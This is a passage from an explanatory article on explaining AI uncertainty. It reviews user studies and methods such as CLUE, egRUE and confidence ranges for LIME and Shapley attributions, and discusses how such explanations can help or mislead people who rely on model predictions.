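The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful than explanations of the verdict and to make participants less likely to accept wrong predictions, but they found neither effect. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

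Participants did like having explanations. On a five-point scale, they rated both kinds 3.8 or 3.9 on average for helping them judge the assistant's reliability, compared with 3.3 for the repeated verdict.

### What people used

Participants said they had used the source documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. They named the explanation in 52%, the verdict in 41% and the certainty score in 31%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that put sources behind links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Warren and colleagues think more people opened the documents here because they were on the same page, though people may also take more care over fact-checking than over ordinary questions.

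Explanations made people less likely to open every document. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Those two groups did not accept significantly more wrong predictions, so they may have learned enough from the explanations.

The documents are evidence about the claim itself, not an explanation of the model or an estimate of its uncertainty, so people's preference for them fits Fok's argument that users mainly need a way to verify the answer. But all three groups had them, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions. People can also misjudge evidence. The researchers hid the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

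### A certainty score that could not find errors

The design also limits what the experiment shows about uncertainty. The researchers chose the claims so that the assistant was right half the time whether its certainty was high or low, which made the certainty score useless for spotting errors. Participants still followed it, accepting 63% of predictions when certainty was above 50% and 47% when it was below. Explanations of a score that did help to spot errors might have done better.

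The researchers based the percentage on the entropy of the model's probabilities for three labels (true, false and not enough information), so it was also not the probability that the verdict was right. If the model gives these labels probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.88 bits, out of a possible 1.58. On a scale where an even three-way split counts as 0% and a single certain label as 100%, this model's certainty is 44%. A reader who sees "44%" would probably think the verdict was more likely wrong than right, although the model gave it a probability of 80%.

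### Turning conflicts between documents into text

Warren and colleagues produced their explanations of uncertainty with a method from Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, and then edited them lightly by hand. The method is called CLUE, and works as follows for a claim and two documents:

1. Calculate the model's uncertainty from the entropy of its verdict.
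2. Find the passages that the model connects most strongly. A language model contains many attention heads, components that control how much each piece of text influences the others. The method takes the head that matters most to the verdict and averages the influence in both directions between each pair of words from different texts. It then groups strongly linked words into pairs of passages.
3. Have a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
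4. Give the original model the three most important pairs, and have it write its verdict and describe how each pair affects its certainty.

A second version also makes the model focus on those passages as it writes, by cutting the weight of all other text in 100 attention heads to a hundredth of its usual value. Both versions need access to the model's internals, so a user of a commercial chatbot could not apply them.

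One claim in the experiment was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The assistant labelled this false with 31% certainty. A sentence in one of the documents denied that a professor had said this. According to the explanation, the sentence raised the assistant's certainty because it contradicted the claim. But the explanation also listed the part of the sentence describing what the professor had supposedly said as lowering certainty, because it matched the claim. A reader can see that repeating a claim to deny it does not support it. If the explanation is accurate, the assistant's certainty was lowered for a bad reason and the reader can ignore the 31%, but if it is inaccurate, it is only confusing. One participant called some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused".

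Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text, measured how much the entropy changed, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. When they just asked a model to explain its uncertainty, the correlation between entropy changes and mentions was slightly negative, from −0.03 to −0.13. With CLUE it ranged from about 0.01 to 0.10. The test is crude, since even a good explanation has little reason to mention a stray adverb. But a correlation of 0.10 means the mentions account for only about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes.

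Twelve people also ranked three explanations, two of which came from CLUE. They put a CLUE explanation first for overall quality 68% of the time, but chance alone would give 67%. The results for helpfulness (73%) and avoiding repetition (76%) were somewhat better. The raters slightly preferred the first version of CLUE to the second, although the second reflected the model's uncertainty more closely.

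CLUE covers only uncertainty that comes from the documents. If the model is unsure because a document is missing, or because it has too little information about the subject, the explanation will still be about the passages the model has.

### The smallest change that would make a model sure

An older, unrelated method for images and tables is also called CLUE. It searches for the smallest change to an input that would make the model sure of its answer (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020, *Getting a CLUE*). This is a counterfactual, like the change that would have reversed a loan refusal, but the goal is certainty.

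The method uses a second network, trained to compress inputs into a short code z and to rebuild them from it. Starting from the code for the original input x₀, it adjusts z step by step to minimise

L(z) = H(x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

x(z) is the input rebuilt from the code, H is the model's uncertainty about it, and d is its distance from the original. Suppose the uncertainty about a loan applicant is 0.9. If a small change at a distance of 0.2 lowers it to 0.3, the total is 0.5. A larger change at a distance of 0.7 that lowers it to 0.1 has a total of 0.8. The method would choose the small change.

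Searching through codes keeps the result realistic, whereas a direct search of the pixels could find meaningless noise that makes the model sure. But using codes also introduces a new source of error. Antorán and colleagues found that if the second network is too weak to reproduce some details of an image, the explanation marks those details even though they are unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

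Forty graduate students in machine learning, in four groups of ten, took part in a test of CLUE. Each question showed them a case the model was unsure about and one it was sure about, and they had to predict whether it would be sure about a third. In one question, the first two cases were defendants who differed in race, previous reoffending and number of prior convictions. Students predicted correctly 82% of the time when CLUE had made the second case. They scored 62% with a case a person had chosen for its similarity to the first, 62% with a random one, and 53% with one from a simpler method that assumes the model is linear.

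This is good evidence that the explanations helped specialists understand when the model was unsure. The students did not have to judge whether the model was right, so the study does not show that the explanations would help anyone decide whether to rely on it.

One case can also have several explanations. *Getting a CLUE* suggests repeating the search from different starting points, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) describes a way to produce a varied set of them. As with refused loans, someone then has to choose which ones to show.

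### A medical study with five experts

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, a paper from August 2026, divide a model's uncertainty among the features of a patient. Their method, egRUE, adds a network that tries to rebuild the patient's data from the summary that the model uses for its prediction. The uncertainty score is

score = Σ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| × ωⱼ

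where xⱼ is the value of feature j, x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value, and ωⱼ is the feature's share of the importance in a feature attribution. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the uncertainty.

In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty score was 0.92, of which smoking contributed 0.48. An oncologist said the record showed only that the man smoked, and doctors would need to know how much. The total score alone would not have prompted that question. But the method had found only that the network could not reconstruct an important value. The oncologist supplied the reason, as doctors had supplied the likely reason for the asthma rule.

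The score itself ranked errors fairly well on four medical datasets, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.93. The researchers then showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells. The model's predictions were correct with low uncertainty for three images, wrong with high uncertainty for three, and wrong with low uncertainty for three. The experts first saw each prediction with its uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty and reported whether this changed their confidence.

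When they saw only the score, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanation tended to raise their confidence when the model was right, and to lower it when the model was wrong and its uncertainty was high. When the model was wrong and its uncertainty was low, the effect was mixed, and in four of 15 responses the explanation made an expert more confident in the wrong answer. The experts said this happened because the explanation matched their own doubts. The abstract reports that confidence in incorrect predictions fell, but does not mention this exception.

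Five experts are too few to show how often a reaction happens, though they can show that it does happen. Even if all five had reacted the same way, the 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who would do so would run from about 48% to 100%. Having 45 responses doesn't help much, because each expert gave nine of them. No group looked at the images a second time without an explanation, so some of the changes may have come from the second look. The study is still useful as a warning, because four responses are enough to show that an explanation of uncertainty can strengthen belief in a wrong answer.

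### Error bars on explanations

The two ideas can also be combined the other way round, by estimating how uncertain an explanation is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, did this for two common kinds of feature attribution, Shapley values and LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original:

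output ≈ φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ + ε

Each z shows whether a feature is present in the copy, each φ is that feature's importance, and ε is the part of the output the formula misses. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations.

Slack and colleagues calculate a range for each φ. In one example, about a defendant's risk of being arrested again, the ranges calculated from 100 copies overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies the ranges were narrower, and the defendant's sex clearly mattered most. Halving the width of a range takes about four times as many copies. When a lender refuses an application, it could use such ranges to avoid naming a "principal reason" that another run of the software would contradict.

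The ranges were fairly accurate: those meant to hold 95% of the time contained the value from a much longer run in 91% to 97% of cases for LIME and 88% to 98% for Shapley values. But this accuracy shows only that the method would give about the same answer if run again. If the model curves sharply near the input, a straight-line formula describes it badly however many copies the software makes, yet the range for φ still shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. Slack and colleagues measure that misfit separately, through ε, so a display with only the narrow ranges could make a poor explanation look reliable.

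The researchers also asked 31 people to recognise handwritten digits after hiding the parts that an explanation marked as important. People made more mistakes when the new method chose the parts (31%, against 26% for ordinary LIME), so it had found more informative ones. Nobody in the study used the ranges to make a decision.

### Faults inherited from both parts

An explanation of uncertainty is only as good as the uncertainty estimate. The pneumonia model would have shown little uncertainty about patients with asthma, so there would have been nothing to explain. Antorán and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting that a system explain its prediction when it is sure and its uncertainty when it is not. A doctor might then at least see that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk.

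*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds any explanation and reports that it has too little data. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the system offers a counterfactual, because the case probably lies where the classes overlap, so a small change would alter the result. If both are low, it offers a feature attribution. The researchers found that each type of explanation was more stable, or closer to the original case, under the conditions in which the rule would use it, but they did not test the rule on users.

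Both proposals depend on the uncertainty estimate to choose the right explanation. If a skin-disease classifier is confident about a disease it has never seen, the system will treat the case as familiar and explain the wrong diagnosis.

Failures to flag wrong answers and failures to explain the uncertainty correctly add up. Suppose a system flags 70 of 100 wrong answers as uncertain and gives the real cause of its uncertainty for 60% of those. Users then get an accurate warning for 42 of the errors, a warning with a false reason for 28, and no warning for 30. A false reason could send users to check the wrong part of an answer, when a plain uncertainty score might have led them to check all of it.

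An explanation of uncertainty can also persuade users, since a system that explains why it is unsure may seem careful. The blood-cell experts became more confident when the system's uncertainty matched their own. But in the fact-checking experiment, explanations did not make participants significantly more likely to accept wrong predictions. Warren and colleagues suggest this may be because the explanations quoted passages that participants could compare with the documents. They also warn that selective or out-of-context quotes could mislead users, who might not notice the problem in longer or more complex documents.
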